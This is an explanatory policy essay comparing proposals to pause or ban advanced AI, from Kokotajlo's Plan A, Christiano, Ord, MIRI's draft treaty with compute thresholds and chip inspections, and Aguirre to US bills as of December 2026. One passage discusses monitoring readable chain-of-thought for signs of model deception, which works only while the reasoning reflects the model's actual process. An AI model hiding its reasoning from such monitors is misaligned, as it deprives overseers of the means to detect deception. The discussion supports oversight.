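In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Daniel Kokotajlo explained in an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and let each other verify compliance. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when developers would stop at systems that outperform top human experts. Those systems would help researchers solve alignment, and superintelligence would follow in about 2040.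 If alignment was still unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

Companies would publish nearly all their research. Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices and see what values a company is giving its AI. Openness would also help other companies and countries catch up, which is a benefit under the plan because it spreads power. Each government, rather than a world regulator, would regulate its own companies and let other governments verify the results.

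The plan also tries to make the slowdown reversible. Chips would pile up during the slow years, so if the deal collapsed, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Kokotajlo therefore wants countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it collapses. But after tenfold growth, that would mean destroying 90% of the world's computing power, and after hundredfold growth 99%. The plan also expects only 8% of Americans to have paid work by 2036–37, with a citizens' dividend from the AI economy supporting the rest. A government that destroyed its data centres then would be destroying most of its citizens' income. The promise to destroy them is believable in the first few years, but much less so as people come to depend on AI.

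Under the plan, governments would let their economies double in size every year, which is hardly restraint by ordinary standards. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5–20%. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. As a first step, he suggests that the United States regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. One such rule might require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

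### Halting one line of work

Paul Christiano made a narrower proposal in November 2026: companies should stop looking for better training methods until they can protect their weights and research secrets. As Patel summarises the reasoning, if China stole a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the company that built it could no longer slow down, even if it saw its models going wrong. The halt is meant to preserve the option of stopping later, when it might matter most.

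It is less clear what would end the halt. Patel's summary mentions only security, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, takes the proposal to mean a halt until both security and alignment are ready. Waiting for both could make the halt many years longer. Auditors can test security by hiring people to attack a company's systems, but nobody has a comparable test for alignment. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A halt to new methods would also leave companies free to train bigger models with the methods they already have, unless governments limited computing power too.

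Christiano wants companies to guard their research secrets, whereas Kokotajlo wants them to publish. Secrecy makes sense when there is no agreement to stop, since published methods help anyone who refuses to. Under a verified agreement, publishing makes sense because openness helps everyone see that the others have stopped. Since nobody can take back a published method, governments that doubt an agreement will hold should secure the research first and publish it later.

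Ord suggests a different candidate for an immediate ban, which is training models to reason in a form that people can't read. Many models work through a problem in ordinary language before answering, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. A company might gain some efficiency by making the reasoning unreadable, but Ord thinks that would be a terrible trade, and that research making it attractive could be among the most harmful ever done. AI companies already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning, so an agreement between them might be enough to protect it. This ban would probably require less sacrifice than any other available form of restraint, but it would help only as long as the written reasoning reflected what the model was doing.

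### A moratorium or a pause

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. The difference matters most when nobody makes a decision, because a pause then expires, while a moratorium stays in force.

The reasoning about option value favors a moratorium that lasts until it is lifted over a pause that expires on a set date. If a pause expires while the danger remains, somebody may take a step that nobody can undo. If a moratorium continues after the danger has passed, people lose some of the benefits of AI, including lives it would have saved, but they can still lift it the following year. A pause does have advantages. It is easier to agree on, and its supporters must justify each renewal. It would also suit someone who accepts Bostrom's estimate that most of the useful safety work would take about a year.

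Ord has not decided exactly what a moratorium should forbid, but he suggests three possible limits.

- **A ceiling on capability.** This comes closest to the purpose of the argument. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might discover that it had broken the rule only afterwards.
- **A speed limit on yearly gains.** People could learn as they went, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. But a speed limit alone only postpones superhuman AI, so it would need a stopping point as well.
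- **A cap on using AI for AI research.** Regulators could measure this in computing power or in tokens, and it targets the feedback loop that worries Ord most. It would do little if human researchers could reach superhuman AI without much help.

### A treaty ban

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, shows what a worldwide ban might involve. It limits the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model:

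| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The treaty's upper limit would forbid anyone to train another model the way DeepSeek-R1 was trained. That Chinese model, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but could give them no more than 10²³ operations of further training. Within 120 days, governments would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. The treaty would restrict research into better general training methods and faster AI chips, but work on specific uses, such as drug discovery and self-driving cars, could continue.

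The United States and China would govern the treaty at first, and other powerful countries might join them later. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without worldwide enforcement, they might gain a couple of years. Under the draft, members would therefore pressure countries that stay out, starting with export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb an AI project anywhere in the world.

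A member country could leave the ban with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would make it very hard for one country to leave alone, though the members could still end the ban together. That restriction is reasonable if superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, but it would leave few options for a government that came to think the ban was a mistake.

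Part of the draft treaty may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Christiano now says AI development is increasingly automated, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to monitor what existing models do as well as stop people from training new ones.

### Building tools instead

Aguirre would ban AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, which would cover human-level AI as well as superintelligence. He would also cap the computing power for training and running AI, and require stronger safety guarantees for riskier systems. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would have some legal protection, which would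 encourage companies to build them.

Liability could work well for ordinary accidents, but it can't deter anyone from causing a catastrophe that leaves no court to hear the case. Preventing irreversible harm would have to depend mainly on caps on computing power.

This proposal rules out the most because it calls for a different kind of AI, whereas a moratorium only delays the same kind. Aguirre allows that humanity might eventually choose to build more independent systems, but only once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. Meanwhile, tools that help experts do their jobs would leave people with more skill and influence than systems that replace those experts, so the proposal protects against gradual disempowerment better than a ban on superintelligence alone. However, people can turn some tools into agents quite easily, by writing software that feeds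 a model's answers back to it and carries out the actions it suggests. Nobody could prevent this if the tool had open weights.

### Checking that others comply

Most of these policies depend on finding chips. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding groups of fewer than 100 could be very difficult. Kokotajlo is more optimistic, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. He expects the first verification devices to cost less than $10 billion in total and to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

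Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. With today's methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so limiting chips to slow connections could let people use AI but not train it. Inspectors could also measure power and heat, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Under the draft treaty, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Researchers who reported violations could get asylum abroad.

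Built-in locks and location checks on chips, like those Aguirre describes, might eventually replace some human inspection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reliable versions would take two to five years to develop, so people would have to do the inspecting at first.

Countries could also destroy equal numbers of chips in front of each other, much as the United States cut up bombers for Soviet satellites to see. Ord suggests this partly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. But as countries destroy declared chips, hidden ones become more important. If a country declares 100,000 chips and hides another 10,000, the hidden chips are about 9% of its total. After it destroys 90,000 of the declared chips, the hidden ones are half of what remains. Countries would therefore need a fairly reliable count before they started.

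Countries could also put chips in a kind of escrow, by placing important data centres in a third country that would seize them if the owner broke the agreement. Or the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Scher and colleagues mention both ideas but leave them out of their draft. Chips in escrow would remain useful while the agreement lasted, which makes escrow cheaper than destruction. Escrow would also be easier to undo, for better or worse, since an owner might get its chips back by bribing or threatening the host.

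### Why a fixed computing limit wears out

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train an equally good model threefold each year. Over five years, that is a 243-fold reduction (3⁵), so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹.

If the computation needed to train a model fell from 10²⁴ operations to 4 × 10²¹, it would be below the draft treaty's lower limit of 10²². It would cross that limit after about 4.2 years, and anyone could then train the model without permission. The 16 chips that the treaty lets people keep privately would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only three days to perform 4 × 10²¹. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the private allowance from 16 chips to about a fifteenth of one. That would mean policing gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider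 morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions reduced the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to a hypothetical 1.3-fold, the same model would stay above the lower limit for more than 17 years. But progress is not always steady. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, alone reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery made in secret could undermine the limits before inspectors noticed.

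Research is also harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. That might expose a large secret project, but a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

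### American law in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the main bills that would impose restraint. The most sweeping is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

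Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, and some people would say today's best models already meet it. The new department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which assumes that people could still destroy it. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill sets no conditions for ending the ban, so only a new law could lift it.

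Two newer proposals would regulate advanced AI without banning it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe both.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the companies used them internally, as well as before release. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

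The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the argument from irreversibility calls for, because it would apply before release and could control the pace of development. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but the Act's main weakness is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. On Christiano's forecast, superintelligence could arrive before then.

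Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but to enact a bill they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. States may act first. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

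### Rules that are hard to repeal

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, objects that rules can be as hard to reverse as technology. Much evidence supports this. Congress's bar on applications to use edited human embryos is in a spending law that expires every year, and Congress has renewed it each time. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave 16 new surveillance provisions an end date, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

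The comparison has limits, because a legislature can quickly repeal even a very old law, whereas no vote could bring back people killed by an AI system. But the objection is stronger against some policies than others. A requirement to keep a shutdown switch would be easy to repeal. MIRI's treaty would be much harder to repeal, because every government on the council that runs it would have to consent to any amendment. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. But it would also let either the United States or China keep the ban in place forever, perhaps because that country was behind in AI and had more to fear from a new race.

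Enforcement would concentrate power too. The draft treaty would let the council switch off chips remotely, so other countries would be giving two governments control over much of their computing power. The other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence, with little to stop them from making their power permanent. That is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because the world would live under the treaty's controls for all that time. Kokotajlo's plan spreads power more widely by having governments inspect each other, but it offers less protection if several of them cheat.

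### Halting too early

How seriously to take Bostrom's warning that a premature pause could discredit later ones depends on when superhuman AI is likely to arrive. Let q be the chance that it arrives this year, and f the share by which a halt now would reduce the chance of getting one later. Assume that a halt now would work, and that a later one would otherwise be certain. Halting now is then better if

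q > (1 − q) × f.

On Christiano's estimate of one in three, halting now is better unless it would cut the chance of a later halt by more than half. Ord's forecast implies about a 10% chance in the next three years, or roughly 3% this year, so halting now would be a mistake if it cut the chance of a later halt by more than about 3%. Both thresholds assume that a later halt is otherwise certain, which favours waiting. If a later halt had only an even chance of happening, both thresholds would double.

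Ord can still support a moratorium now, because people would have little reason to turn against a ban on systems far beyond today's until somebody got close to building one. Stopping all progress immediately, or returning to the training limits of early 2025, would be much more likely to provoke a backlash if the danger turned out to be distant.

### Review clauses

Lawmakers could try to prevent a ban from outliving its purpose by requiring regular reviews. The draft treaty schedules a conference every three years, but only to assess how the treaty was working. If the governing states disagreed, the ban would continue. Reviews can also make rules more permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but when its members reviewed it in 1995, they extended it indefinitely.

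A better clause might keep the ban in place until governments lifted it, since letting it lapse by accident could be irreversible. But the powers to enforce it by searching buildings, questioning researchers or switching off chips would expire every few years unless legislators renewed them. If those powers expired, the ban might not last long, because nobody could enforce it. Legislators could reduce that risk by voting on the powers at least a year before they expired, which would leave time to replace any they rejected.

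Reviewers would also need to know in advance what evidence would count. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their ban, including years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. These are sensible, but somebody still has to judge whether developers have met them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the people who make such judgements. Officials would have to explain the case for safety, predict how the system would behave, challenge the argument and say what they did not understand. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers. If officials failed, the ban would presumably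 stay in place, even if scientists had already learned enough to justify lifting it.
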